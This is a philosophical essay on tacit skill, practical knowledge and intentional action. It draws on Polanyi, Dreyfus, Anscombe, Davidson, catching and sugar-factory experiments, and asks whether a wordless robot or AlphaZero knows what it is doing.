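The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued against the ancient demand that a skill come with an explanation. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others, but usually cannot say how.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi discusses cyclists. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes her upright again. Polanyi worked out how sharp the curve must be. If θ is the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, basic physics gives

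curvature = g × tan θ / v²

At twice the speed, a cyclist leaning at the same angle needs to steer a curve only a quarter as sharp to stay balanced. Hardly any cyclists know this, and Polanyi points out that knowing it would not help them, because nobody can do the calculation while trying to stay upright.

The example shows that a rider can have the skill without knowing the formula, but her method can still be stated, since Polanyi stated it. He also mentions that police can get a good description of a face from a witness by offering a collection of noses, chins and other features to choose from. How much people can tell therefore depends partly on how they are asked.

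Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who wrote about skill and the limits of computers, and his brother Stuart made the stronger claim in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners follow rules and experts do not. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her, but an experienced driver does it by feel. In a small experiment, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers read to him at about one a second while he played chess at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. They concluded that he did not need to analyse the position.

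The experiment tested one player against a weaker opponent, so it could easily have missed some loss of strength. Adding numbers occupies inner speech, but chess players may do much of their thinking without words. The experiment is decent evidence that a strong player can find good moves without talking himself through them, but it does not rule out other kinds of thought.

Dreyfus wanted to rule out more than inner speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his view to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that bodily skill does not work through concepts. Dreyfus held that someone absorbed in a game of tennis, or rolling over in bed, needs no mental representation of a goal. On his view, the fielder's concepts play no part in the catch, so there is nothing in it for him to put into words.

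In a 2007 exchange with Dreyfus, the philosopher John McDowell agreed that experts rarely stop to deliberate, but denied that their concepts therefore play no part in what they do. When a person catches a frisbee, he says, she is putting into practice a concept of something to do, namely catching *this*. She need not have a concept of each movement that contributes to the catch. She also need not have put her concept into words, as long as she could, if necessary by using a word like "this".

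Dreyfus and McDowell disagreed about Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base. Dreyfus thought that Knoblauch's throwing was ruined because he had begun to think about it. McDowell answered that Knoblauch had begun to think about the movements that make up a throw, which does not show that the idea of throwing the ball to first base had been absent from his good throws.

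This seems right, but it is hard to confirm that the idea was present. If someone stops a chess player in a fast game and asks about his last move, he will probably give a sensible answer, and McDowell takes this ability as a mark of concepts at work. But the player might make the answer up on the spot, as people sometimes do when asked about their reasons. McDowell requires the player to be able to say what he is doing and perhaps why, but not to describe his technique correctly, so a fielder who is wrong about his gaze is not a counterexample.

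Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, rejects the idea that experts perform best without thinking. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that they often plan, monitor and deliberate while performing at their best. She criticises experiments in which attention seems to harm experts' performance. In one well-known example, footballers dribbled a ball while keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched it. Skilled players dribbled worse, but players do not normally keep track of this, so the task may have distracted them.

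*Cognitive Mediation of Putting* gives Montero some support. Golfers thought aloud while they putted, and the more skilled players voiced more thoughts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of their movements, and the paper concludes that skilled players develop better ways of planning and analysing a putt. Asking people to speak may itself make them think more. But if the result is roughly right, experts do think as they play, though no more than less skilled players do about how their arms move. Her claim is therefore compatible with Polanyi's.

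### Four experiments on skill and report

The method for catching a ball is simple enough that psychologists can check what people say about it. A fielder running forward speeds up if his gaze starts to fall and slows down if it starts to rise faster and faster. Reed and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people know this. They first asked 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games how they would decide whether to run forwards or backwards. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was wrong about how fielders use it. The others either credited "experience" or said they would look for the highest point of the ball's flight. Fielders cannot be relying on the highest point, because they set off in the right direction before the ball reaches it, and someone the ball is approaching cannot see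 when it gets there.

In the second experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked them to imagine five throws. Judges gave one point for a correct description of how the gaze would move and half a point for a partly correct one. The students scored 98 per cent on the easiest throw but 28 per cent on a ball caught at eye level, where most thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were about equally confident each time. Those who played for a university or region did no better than those who hardly played.

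The high scores may not show any knowledge of the method either. Reed and colleagues suggest that people picture the flight from the side and assume their gaze goes up and down with the ball. That assumption happens to give the right answer for a ball that lands short. The students could have reached all their answers, right and wrong, by the same mistaken reasoning.

In the third experiment, which offered seven descriptions, six of the eight people who chose wrongly were close to the truth. They chose "up and then remaining constant", which is nearly right because the gaze rises more and more slowly. The other two chose a description in which the gaze drops sharply at the end.

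A medical case shows that a person can learn a skill without remembering the practice. In 1953, surgeons treated the epilepsy of a man known as H.M. by removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner (1962) had him trace the outline of a five-pointed star while he watched his hand in a mirror, which is awkward at first because the reflection reverses some of the movements. He improved over ten trials and kept improving on later days, although he did not remember having done the task before.

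Some philosophers infer that the brain stores know-how and knowledge of facts in separate systems, and therefore that know-how cannot be knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer reply that H.M. could not begin until someone told him what the task was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to think that his performance depended on both systems. H.M. needed the instructions, but they cannot explain why he improved, because they were no more informative on the last trial than on the first. Stanley and Krakauer can attribute the improvement to motor acuity, but then they agree that what H.M. gained from practice was not knowledge of facts, and the remaining dispute is about whether to call it know-how.

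H.M. is weaker evidence than the catchers about whether someone with a skill must be able to state their method. He could not remember learning, but he might still have correctly described what his hand was doing while he was tracing.

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) studied a task that requires decisions and not deft movements, in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. Their participants ran a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, and they tried to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. The computer worked out the next output from a rule they did not see:

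new output = 2 × workers − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

Here output is in thousands of tons and workers are in hundreds. If the factory is producing 6,000 tons and the manager employs 900 workers, output becomes 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons, leaving out the random part. If she then keeps the workforce steady, which seems sensible, output falls to 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and it will keep alternating between the two. To reach the target, she needs to choose a number halfway between the present output and the target. When output is 6,000 tons, that number is 7.5, or 750 workers.

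With practice, people got better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. When Berry and Broadbent explained how to control it, people's answers improved but their control did not. The explanation improved control only if people also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. So practice and explanation can each improve one ability without the other, though an explanation can sometimes improve control too if something makes people apply it.

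Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (2008) tested whether describing a skill makes people worse at it. According to the University of Michigan's *Over-thinking and motor skills*, 80 golfers learned an unusual putt until they sank three in a row, spent several minutes either describing it or doing an unrelated task, and then putted until they sank three in a row again. Among the better players, those who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts the second time as those who had not. Describing it made no significant difference to the weaker players. Flegal and Anderson proposed that memory for facts competes with memory for movements, and that good players suffer more because they rely more on memory for movements.

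Medical Xpress (2009) described the two groups as skilled and novice golfers, but the weaker group had been playing for about six years on average. When other psychologists ran a similar experiment with 80 people who had never played golf, describing the putt seemed to hold back those who had learned by making many mistakes. These learners had relied more on consciously working out what to do, so competition between the two kinds of memory does not obviously explain the result.

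The players in the golf experiments described their skill for several minutes, so the experiments do not show that they had no account of it. How this affected their putting does not show whether their descriptions were true.

### Whether the questions were good enough

A person may know more about her method than an experiment reveals. Shanks and St. John argued in 1994 that most of the evidence for unreportable knowledge does not rule this out, and they set two conditions for a convincing experiment. The *information criterion* is that the experimenter must ask about the information that controls the behaviour. The *sensitivity criterion* is that the experimenter must do everything reasonable to draw out what the person knows.

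Reed and colleagues describe an experiment that seems to fail the first condition. People stood on a platform and tilted it to follow a moving target. One 25-second stretch of the target's path was repeated, and they got better at it without noticing the repetition. But a later analysis found other regularities in the movement that they were more likely to have learned. If so, asking them about the repeated stretch did not test whether they were aware of what they had learned.

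The sugar factory may have the same problem. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey (1995) found that people did well mostly in situations they had met before and handled correctly. This suggests that they had memorised particular cases, such as what to do when output is 8,000 with a given number of workers, and had not learned the rule. Someone who relies on memorised cases will do badly on questions about the rule because she doesn't know it, not because she knows it and cannot express it.

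The second condition matters for a popular experiment in which people study strings of letters and then judge whether new strings follow the same hidden grammar. They do better than chance but cannot state the rules. Reed and colleagues note, however, that people can largely pick out the relevant pairs and repetitions of letters when made to guess. Like Polanyi's witness with the collection of noses, they can tell more than they do when simply asked for the rules.

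The catching experiments meet both conditions better than most. For a rival account to be true, fielders would have to control something other than the angle of gaze. Reed and colleagues answer that any such quantity would have to rise and fall with the angle. A person who was conscious of that quantity should then have been able to work out the answer once the experimenters drew attention to the angle. This is plausible, but it assumes that people are good at drawing that inference in the second or so after a catch.

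Better questions did help. The average score for a ball caught at eye level was 0.28 when people described an imagined catch in their own words and 0.53 when they chose a description just after a real one, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051). Reed and colleagues accept that Shanks and St. John had a point about the sensitivity of the questions. But such doubts are much more persuasive when people say nothing, since they may be keeping an uncertain belief to themselves, than when they confidently give a wrong answer.

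### False beliefs about one's own method

Intellectualism has trouble with skilled people who are confidently wrong about what they are doing. The philosophers Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson (2016) use another example from catching, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. During a catch, a player's eyes jump ahead to where the ball is going to be, but players believe they are watching the ball the whole time.

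The argument is that the players know how to catch, and that they do it partly by jumping ahead with their eyes. If knowing how to catch is knowing that this is a way to catch, they must believe that it is, since people generally believe what they know. But they don't believe it, so their know-how must be something else.

An intellectualist might first reply that a person can hold a true belief alongside a false one. A man may insist that his keys are in the drawer while reaching into his coat pocket, where they are. We might say that part of him knew all along. To say the same of the catchers, the intellectualist needs a notion of belief that does not depend on what the catchers would say.

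The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief functionally. On his definition, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Suppose Athena wants to catch balls and intentionally does so in game after game, using a method that includes the eye jumps. She is disposed to do what the method involves, and if the method is a way to catch a ball, doing so gets her what she wants. By Stalnaker's definition, then, she believes that the method is a way to catch a ball, whatever she tells her teammates.

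Athena's mistaken belief has effects too. If she coached children, she would tell them never to take their eyes off the ball. So her avowed belief guides what she says and teaches, while her functional belief guides how she catches. Calling both beliefs is not absurd, but then asking her what she believes will reveal only one of them.

The functional definition risks giving people too many beliefs. Susie, who annoys Joe by tapping on her cigarette pack, wants to annoy him and is disposed to tap, and tapping gets her what she wants. But nobody would say she believes that tapping annoys Joe. A defender of Stalnaker can point out that Athena catches the ball intentionally, while Susie does not annoy Joe intentionally by tapping. But Athena's eye jumps, on their own, seem no more intentional than the taps. Her eyes go where the ball is heading and would go elsewhere if it were heading elsewhere,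 whereas Susie would tap just the same if Joe were out of the room. If that is the difference, then the fit between movement and goal explains most of the contrast, and it is not clear what the word "belief" adds.

Without denying that hidden beliefs ever exist, Brownstein and Michaelson argue that the reasons for accepting them elsewhere may not carry over to cases like catching. An intellectualist could instead give up the assumption that knowledge requires belief. *Knowing Without Believing* (2011) defends the view that people sometimes know a fact without clearly believing it. For instance, a nervous student may write the right date in an exam while feeling sure that she is guessing. That essay leaves open whether knowing how is different, and the student is not much like Athena, who is confident of something false and does not merely lack confidence in the truth.

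Stalnaker concludes that intellectualists about know-how should not be intellectualists about belief and knowledge. They can say that Athena knows a fact about how she catches only if they allow that people can know facts they would sincerely deny. This saves their theory, but it means that knowing a fact does not require being able to state it. So neither side of the dispute can use know-how to argue that a skill must come with an explanation.

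### What the skilled can still say

Catching a ball, at least, is a skill people can have without a true account of how they do it, unless demonstrating it counts as an account. Reed and colleagues suggest it might even be useful that a fielder's beliefs about how he catches don't affect the mechanism that controls his running. Many of their participants thought that a fielder's gaze goes up and then down, but a fielder who ran so as to make this happen would never reach the ball.

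Reed and colleagues also mention an artificial catcher built by McLeod and Maass (2003), who started with a set of simple neural networks, kept the ones that got closest to the ball and recombined them. After about 50 rounds, they had a network that controlled its speed just as people do. Reed and colleagues think people also store this method in the connections between neurons, in a form they cannot put into words. They call this knowledge. Others may reserve that word for what a person can state or reason with, but the choice of definition does not affect how well anyone catches.

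It is still reasonable to demand explanations from a doctor, because her patients have to decide whether to accept a treatment and her students have to learn when to use it. But their need for an explanation doesn't show that giving one is what makes her good at medicine.

The people in these experiments could nearly always say what they were doing, even when they were wrong about how they did it. The catchers knew they were trying to catch a ball, and the people running the sugar factory knew they were aiming for 9,000 tons. H.M. was the exception, because he did not know what the task was until someone told him. Until then he could not set out to trace the star, however much skill he had gained from practice.

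## Knowing what one is doing

H.M. had to be told what his task was, which fits an old view of action. Aristotle held that a person who acts voluntarily knows, among other things, what he is doing, to whom and why. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that anyone who is intentionally doing something knows that they are doing it. She called this *practical knowledge*. If she is right, Larry Bird did not intentionally make the passes that he noticed only afterwards, and a trained system does nothing intentionally unless one of its states amounts to knowing what it is doing.

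### The question "Why?"

Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why are you doing that?", understood as a request for a reason, applies to it. If a man sawing a plank sincerely replies, "I was not aware I was doing that," the question does not apply, and he was not sawing it intentionally. Whether the question applies depends on how the action is described. Davidson's example is a man who intentionally flips a switch without knowing that this alerts a burglar, so he does not alert the burglar intentionally.

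Anscombe's best-known example is a man who is moving his arms up and down to operate a pump. He is operating it to pump water into a house, and he is pumping the water, which contains poison, to poison the people who live there. He wants to kill them to bring about world peace. Each of these answers to the question "Why?" gives the reason for what came before it. All but the last are also wider descriptions of what he is already doing at the pump, while world peace is a result he hopes will follow.

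Now suppose he has no idea that the water contains poison. He can answer the first questions as before, but if someone asks why he is poisoning the family, he will say he was not aware that he was. His arms move in the same way and the same people die, but he is not poisoning them intentionally.

Suppose also that the pump squeaks. If he notices, he knows that he is making a noise, but only because he can hear it. Anscombe thought that he knows in a different way that he is pumping water.

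### Knowing without observation

Anscombe held that people know all their intentional actions *without observation*. Someone writing on a board, for example, can know what she is writing without looking, while anyone else has to look to find out. Philosophers have found this kind of knowledge hard to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they broadly agree that such knowledge is not inferred, and that people also know the position of their limbs without observation.

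The idea is plausible for raising an arm but puzzling for painting a wall yellow, another of Anscombe's examples, because it seems the painter would have to look to know that the wall is turning yellow. Anscombe rejected the answer that the painter knows without observation only what she is trying to do, and has to look to find out what is happening to the wall. Her formula was "I do what happens." *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun 2016) explains that for Anscombe, opening a window simply is moving in certain ways with a certain result. If the agent's knowledge without observation covered only her movements, the opening of the window would look like an accidental consequence of what she did.

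To isolate practical knowledge, Anscombe imagined a man who directs the construction of a building that he cannot see and receives no reports about. A superhuman imagination lets him work out what stage the building has reached and what to order next. An onlooker learns what the workers are building by watching them, but the director knows because he has decided what they will build and they are following his orders. She borrowed a phrase from Thomas Aquinas to describe practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands," in contrast to knowledge that comes from the things known.

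"Cause" here partly means that the director's plan makes the work the construction of this particular house and sets the standard for doing it correctly. If a carpenter hangs a door in the wrong place, the mistake is in the work, not the plan, whereas if the onlooker writes down the wrong position, the mistake is in his notes. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe also meant that practical knowledge causes actions in the ordinary way, as a push moves a door.

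The director shows what practical knowledge might be like, but not that real people have it. Some philosophers have looked for a less mysterious source. Some suggest that people know what they are doing because they feel their bodies moving. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, objects that this feedback takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, while a teacher who has planned what to write knows it before she starts. Sarah Paul suggests instead that people know their intentions and rapidly infer from them what they are doing, without noticing the inference. This is easier to believe than direct knowledge of a wall, since people usually do what they intend, but it gives up Anscombe's idea that the knowledge is immediate.

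### Two arguments for the knowledge condition

People reply "I was not aware I was doing that" when they had no inkling of what they were doing, so the reply shows at most that intentional action requires some inkling of what one is doing, not that it requires knowledge. Anyone who is asked "Why are you sawing that plank?" can also gather from the question itself that they are sawing a plank.

A better argument connects action with assertion:

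1. Anyone who is intentionally doing something is in a position to assert correctly that she is doing it.
2. A person can correctly assert only what she knows.
3. So anyone who is intentionally doing something knows that she is doing it.

Many philosophers accept the second premise, partly because it explains why it sounds wrong to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." The first premise is doubtful if an agent can do something intentionally when she can say only that she *thinks* she is doing it. The first premise is also hard to apply to an agent without language, because it would have to mean that the agent could correctly assert what it is doing if it could speak. To judge whether that is true, we would first have to decide whether the agent knows what it is doing, which is what the argument is supposed to settle.

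The other main argument, which does not involve speech, begins with things that take time. Piñeros Glasscock sets it out in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* before rejecting its conclusion. A stone can be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if someone catches it halfway. But a stone flicked just hard enough to move a few centimetres is not rolling to the bottom. So a thing is doing something only if it will finish unless something interferes, and its finishing would be no accident.

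When Ann walks to the shop, her own plan keeps her on course. She is taking these steps to reach the corner, where she will turn left and carry on to the shop, and she knows how to carry out the plan. She therefore represents herself as walking to the shop, which gives her the belief that she is doing so. The belief is true, and her know-how ensures that this is no accident. A belief that is true and not by accident seems to be knowledge.

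The argument explains why the plan matters. If a man fires at one person and the noise gives another a fatal heart attack, he does not kill the second person intentionally, even if he would have liked to, because the death was not part of carrying out his plan. But the last step of the argument is doubtful, because Ann's skill may explain why she succeeds even if her belief could easily have been false.

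### The carbon copier

Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible copies with carbon paper. The man neither knows nor confidently believes that he is succeeding. But Davidson thought that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. For many years most philosophers of action took this to refute Anscombe.

Her defenders reply that the story could describe two different situations. Usually the man can check the stack when he has finished writing and, if only six copies are legible, put in more paper and write again. In that case he may know all along that he is making ten copies, even though he does not know that this attempt will be enough, just as a driver who has taken a wrong turn may still know that she is driving to a friend's house.

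If he has only one attempt, he does not know that he is making ten copies. The philosopher Michael Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket and happens to win. Will Small compares him to an untrained, slow runner attempting a four-minute mile. Both conclude that even if he succeeds, he does not make ten copies intentionally in the sense that interested Anscombe.

Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, distinguishes success that is a fluke from success that surprises the agent. Suppose a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die and wins unless that number comes up. She has a five in six chance of winning, but if she wins, she does not do so intentionally. A nervous dancer who thinks she will probably fall can still perform a difficult move intentionally because she has mastered it. The copier is more like the dancer than like someone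 who wins a lottery. If he can press hard enough to mark ten sheets, his success comes from an ability he could use again, whatever he thinks of his chances.

Surveys suggest that most people agree with Davidson. The encyclopedia cites Vekony, Mele and Rose (2021), whose results appear to support the view that an agent can do something intentionally without believing that he is doing it. Piñeros Glasscock also found in online studies that people generally describe agents in such cases as acting intentionally without knowledge, though he does not readily share that judgment. These results are evidence about how people use the word "intentionally." They are less of a problem for Thompson, who lets people say that the copier acts intentionally if they like, but thinks Anscombe was studying something narrower. Philosophers sometimes keep a well-supported theory despite a few contrary judgments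 about odd cases, but how reasonable that is here depends on whether the exceptions really are odd.

### Cisterns and base hits

John Schwenkler describes a man who is filling one of many cisterns to poison the people in a house. He knows that several of the cisterns are broken, but not which ones, and the one he is filling happens to be sound. He is in control of what he is doing and can explain why he is doing it, so he seems to be filling the cistern intentionally. But he can say only that he *thinks* he is filling it. Even if he is convinced, he could easily have been wrong, since he would have been just as convinced at a broken cistern. We can't reply that he has too little control to be acting intentionally, as we might about the man with one chance to make ten copies.

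In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) argue that people often do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. In the 2003 baseball season, Albert Pujols got a hit in 35.9 per cent of his official at-bats, compared with a major-league average of 26.3 per cent. If he swings with superb control, believes that he is getting a hit, and gets one, Shepherd and Carter think that he gets it intentionally, because it comes from years of practice and not from luck. But a belief that would turn out false nearly two times in three does not seem to be knowledge. They find the same pattern in a golf professional's eight-foot putt, which goes in slightly more than half the time, and in a cook who tries to crack eggs without spilling any down the side of the bowl and often fails.

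Some philosophers might save the knowledge condition by holding that a belief can be knowledge even if it could easily have been false. Shepherd and Carter answer that the batter's belief is not knowledge on other theories either. On one theory, for example, knowledge must come from a highly reliable ability to form true beliefs, and the batter's ability to tell that he is getting a hit is not nearly reliable enough.

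Pavese suggests that an agent in a chancy situation need only know she is sufficiently likely to succeed. Shepherd and Carter reply with the example of Ticha, a basketball player who makes half of a certain kind of shot but thinks she makes about a quarter. When she scores, she seems to do so intentionally, even though her estimate is wrong.

A defender of Anscombe could reply that, in the middle of a swing, it is more natural to say that Pujols is *trying* to get a hit, which he does know. This is a fair point about how people speak, but it does not explain why it seems right to say afterwards that he got the hit intentionally, when nobody would say this of a winner in the game with the die, who had much better odds. The two cases differ in skill, which does not correspond to either the odds or the agent's confidence. Shepherd and Carter suggest that control may therefore be more central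 to intentional action than knowledge is.

### Dirty water

Piñeros Glasscock's own argument rests on a principle about knowledge, not on anyone's judgment about an unusual case. He imagines that Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the underworld with river water. Sisyphus mops from noon, when the water is clean, until midnight, when it has steadily become much filthier than the floors. At first he is cleaning the floors intentionally and knows it. By the end he is only making them dirtier, and he knows that too.

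Divide the day into milliseconds. Sisyphus cannot tell the state of the water at one moment from its state at the next. If he were cleaning at one moment but not a millisecond later, his belief at the first moment would be true only by a hair's breadth, which seems too accidental for knowledge. So for each moment *i*,

if Sisyphus knows at *i* that he is cleaning, then he is cleaning at *i* + 1.

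Anscombe's condition adds that if Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning at *i* + 1, he knows at *i* + 1 that he is. At noon he knows that he is cleaning, so he is cleaning a millisecond later. He then knows that too, so he is cleaning a millisecond after that. Repeating these two steps enough times implies that he is still cleaning the floors when the water is pure filth, which is false. Piñeros Glasscock concludes that Sisyphus must at some moments be intentionally cleaning the floors without knowing it.

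Sisyphus is not even partway through cleaning the floor at midnight, because nobody can be cleaning a floor with filth, just as nobody can be crossing a road in a desert many kilometres from the nearest one. A more interesting objection is that practical knowledge cannot be true by luck, because the agent's own intention makes it true. Piñeros Glasscock answers by returning to Anscombe's director. Suppose the electrician follows his orders perfectly but all the other workers are disobedient or incompetent. The director's belief about the electrician is true, but he has the same grounds for his false beliefs about everyone else, so he does not seem to know what she is doing. Sisyphus cannot tell from his intention whether his water is clean, just as the director cannot tell from his orders whether his workers are obedient.

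The argument depends on the principle that knowledge needs this margin for error, which some philosophers reject. Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, defend a revised knowledge condition meant to avoid the argument. Kirley notes that their defence requires them to deny that any actions are intentional by their nature, as Anscombe thought greeting and marrying were.

### Weaker conditions

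Several philosophers have kept part of Anscombe's idea. David Velleman requires the agent to believe, rather than know, that he is doing the thing. This allows for the man at the cistern, who may believe that he is filling it without knowing that he is, but not for the copier as Davidson describes him, or for the man with the recovered hand, who clenches his fist without believing that he can. Setiya, who raised that last case, requires only that the agent become more confident that he is doing the thing.

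Davidson accepted that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description under which it is intentional. The copier knows that he is writing, and Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat. Sarah Paul describes an absent-minded driver who signals left out of habit and would have to look at the dashboard to find out that she has done so. She still knows that she is driving, and Bird knew that he was playing basketball. But a single pass and a whole game may not be one action under two descriptions, so Bird may still be a counterexample to Davidson's condition.

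Piñeros Glasscock thinks gradual change is a problem for many of these weaker conditions too. Peacocke (2018), in her *comment on action and luminosity*, lists what his argument, if it works, would rule out as requirements on intentional action, including knowing what one is trying to do, knowing what one intends, knowing what one is doing under at least some description, and even having a belief that matches one's intention. She asks whether intentional action would still involve any distinctive understanding of what one is doing. The Sisyphus case is less damaging to the belief requirement, however, because a person can go on believing something until the moment it becomes false.

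Schwenkler gives up the claim that intentional action always involves knowledge, but he holds that it normally does and that some special circumstance must explain each exception. Shepherd and Carter compare this to the statement that cats have tails, which is true although some cats have none. Schwenkler thinks the exceptions are "decidedly unusual," whereas Shepherd and Carter think they are common in everyday activities such as cooking. Both views can be partly right. A cook may not know that she is cracking the eggs without spilling any, but she does know that she is cracking eggs. People usually know what they are doing when it is described as something they can reliably do, but often not when it is described as something more ambitious.

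### Know-how without a statable method

O'Connell (2020) argues in *I do what happens* that two recent accounts of practical knowledge fail to explain how it can produce an action and still not depend on observation. O'Connell proposes including the agent's know-how or skill. Anscombe's director shows why this might help. If he did not know how to build and ordered the roof before the walls, no house would go up, and he would be wrong to think one was. His skill makes his orders effective and, for the same reason, his beliefs about the building true. That would explain why a skilled agent often does not need to look.

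But a person cannot tell from skill alone which cisterns are broken, so this proposal does not save the claim that intentional action always involves knowledge. Kirley adds that people can know how to do something without knowing that they know how, as the nervous dancer does. He concludes that practical knowledge cannot be ordinary factual knowledge, because people who lack confidence cannot have that kind of knowledge.

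Even if practical knowledge includes know-how, agents can state their methods only up to a point. Small holds that someone acting intentionally knows how she is doing it, as well as what she is doing and why. In his example, the man knows that he is replenishing the water supply by operating this pump. The man can add that he operates the pump by moving his arms, but he cannot explain further because, as Newstead observes, people who raise an arm do not know which muscles they are contracting.

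Likewise, the fielder can say that he is catching the ball by running towards it, but he has no further answers. If asked why he was making his gaze rise more and more slowly, he could truthfully say that he was not aware of doing so. By Anscombe's test, he is not controlling his gaze intentionally, so his false belief about it does not count against his awareness that he is catching the ball.

### What a system without language would need

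Suppose a warehouse robot cannot produce sentences but has learned two jobs, filling shelves and clearing them. Engineers find a pattern of activity inside it that differs between the jobs, and changing the pattern makes the robot switch from one to the other. Is this internal representation of the task enough for the robot to know what it is doing?

Whether the robot's pattern meets Velleman's or Setiya's condition depends on what the pattern represents. A thermostat's setting represents the temperature the room is supposed to reach, and it stays the same when the boiler breaks down. If the robot's pattern is only a setting like this, it represents a job to be done, not one in progress. To meet Velleman's condition, which requires belief, the robot would need a state that represents the job as under way and that changes if, for example, the robot detects that the shelf has collapsed. For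 Setiya's weaker condition, a rise in some internal estimate that the job is under way might be enough, and neither condition requires the robot to put anything into words.

To be knowledge and not just belief, a system's representation of what it is doing must be true, and reliable enough that it could not easily have been false. A robot that went on representing itself as filling a shelf while every box fell through would lack such knowledge. Newstead sets out one account of this knowledge, though she does not think it was Anscombe's. On that account, an agent knows what it is doing when it has an intention, intentions of that kind reliably lead to the action in such circumstances, and it is aware of both the intention and the circumstances. A wordless system could clearly satisfy the reliability condition, but whether it could have intentions, or be aware of them, is harder to settle.

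For Anscombe, it also matters whether the state helps produce the action. Suppose the engineers add a camera and a second network that watches the robot's arms and correctly labels the job. The label would be accurate, but the second network would only be observing the job, like the onlooker at the building site. The pattern that steers the robot is a better candidate for knowledge of what it is doing, because it is part of the reason the robot is filling the shelf. On O'Connell's view, the pattern would have to produce the action through skill, so that the robot could, for instance, find another route when a trolley blocked its way. On Paul's view, the robot would not need to know its task directly, but it would need some way to infer what it is doing from its intention.

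Davidson's condition is easier to meet. The robot might represent itself as moving boxes but not as preparing tomorrow's orders. Schwenkler's view does not require knowledge on every occasion. But if a system never represented what it was doing, no special circumstance would explain each failure, and its behaviour would be a different kind of case rather than an exception to the normal one.

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, would reject all these candidates. They argue that intentional action depends on giving reasons to others who can understand and challenge them, and that AI systems, lacking consciousness, only simulate this. They are mainly concerned with people who use AI tools, such as an artist who cannot say why a program shaded part of his drawing as it did. Requiring mutual understanding makes sense where people hold one another to account, but it is less plausible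 as a condition on knowing what one is doing, since the man at the pump knows that he is pumping water before anyone asks him.

AlphaZero's chess network needs a representation of its task less than the robot does, because it only ever plays chess and no part of it has to distinguish chess from anything else. The best candidate for awareness of the act is the program's selection of a single move, which determines what happens on the board and almost always matches it. Someone who accepts Davidson's condition could call this knowledge of the move under one description. A critic could reply that the selection is like the thermostat's setting, because it specifies a move without representing AlphaZero as making it.

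## Knowing why one acts

Walter Payton's remark about his moves suggests that knowing why one is doing something is different from knowing what one is doing. It is also different from knowing how to do it. A person can have a reason for what she does without knowing what that reason is. Some philosophers think that her act is then not fully her own.

### How, why and the reason itself

An electrician who switches off the power before touching a cable knows how to do this and knows she is doing it to avoid a shock. A hotel guest who jabs at the buttons of an unfamiliar heater knows she is doing it because she is cold, but she does not know how to turn up the heat. A man who walks into his kitchen and cannot remember what he came for knows how to get there but not why he went. A woman on a phone call may notice that she has been twisting a friend's puzzle ring without knowing how to take it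 apart or why she picked it up.

The man in the kitchen had a reason, since he wanted the scissors, but he remembers it only when he sits down again. The woman with the puzzle ring may have had no reason at all. Neither could say at the time why they acted, so we can't tell from their inability to explain which of them had a reason.

The word "reason" also has two senses. It can mean a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent knows it. A live cable is a reason to switch off the power even for an electrician who has not noticed that it is live. It can also mean a *motivating reason*, the consideration for which an agent in fact acts. Some explanations of behaviour give neither kind of reason. If a man snaps at his children because he slept badly, his bad night is only a cause of his snapping, not a consideration he acts on.

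### The reason that causes the act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Davidson's account of motivating reasons with a man called Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both from Gus. Either desire, together with the matching belief, would make the trip reasonable. But suppose Larry went only for the haircut. What makes the haircut, rather than the soda, his reason for going?

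Davidson answered in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that Larry's desire for a haircut caused his trip. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein had argued that giving someone's reason makes an action intelligible without naming a cause. Davidson challenged them to explain the difference between a reason Larry merely has and the reason he acts on, since both make his trip intelligible.

If Davidson is right, Larry can be wrong about his own motivating reason, because he can be mistaken about which desire caused him to go to the barber. Davidson accepted this, and thought such mistakes especially likely when one reason is more flattering than the other. For example, someone may want to save Charles pain and also want him out of the way, and may be wrong about which desire caused them to act.

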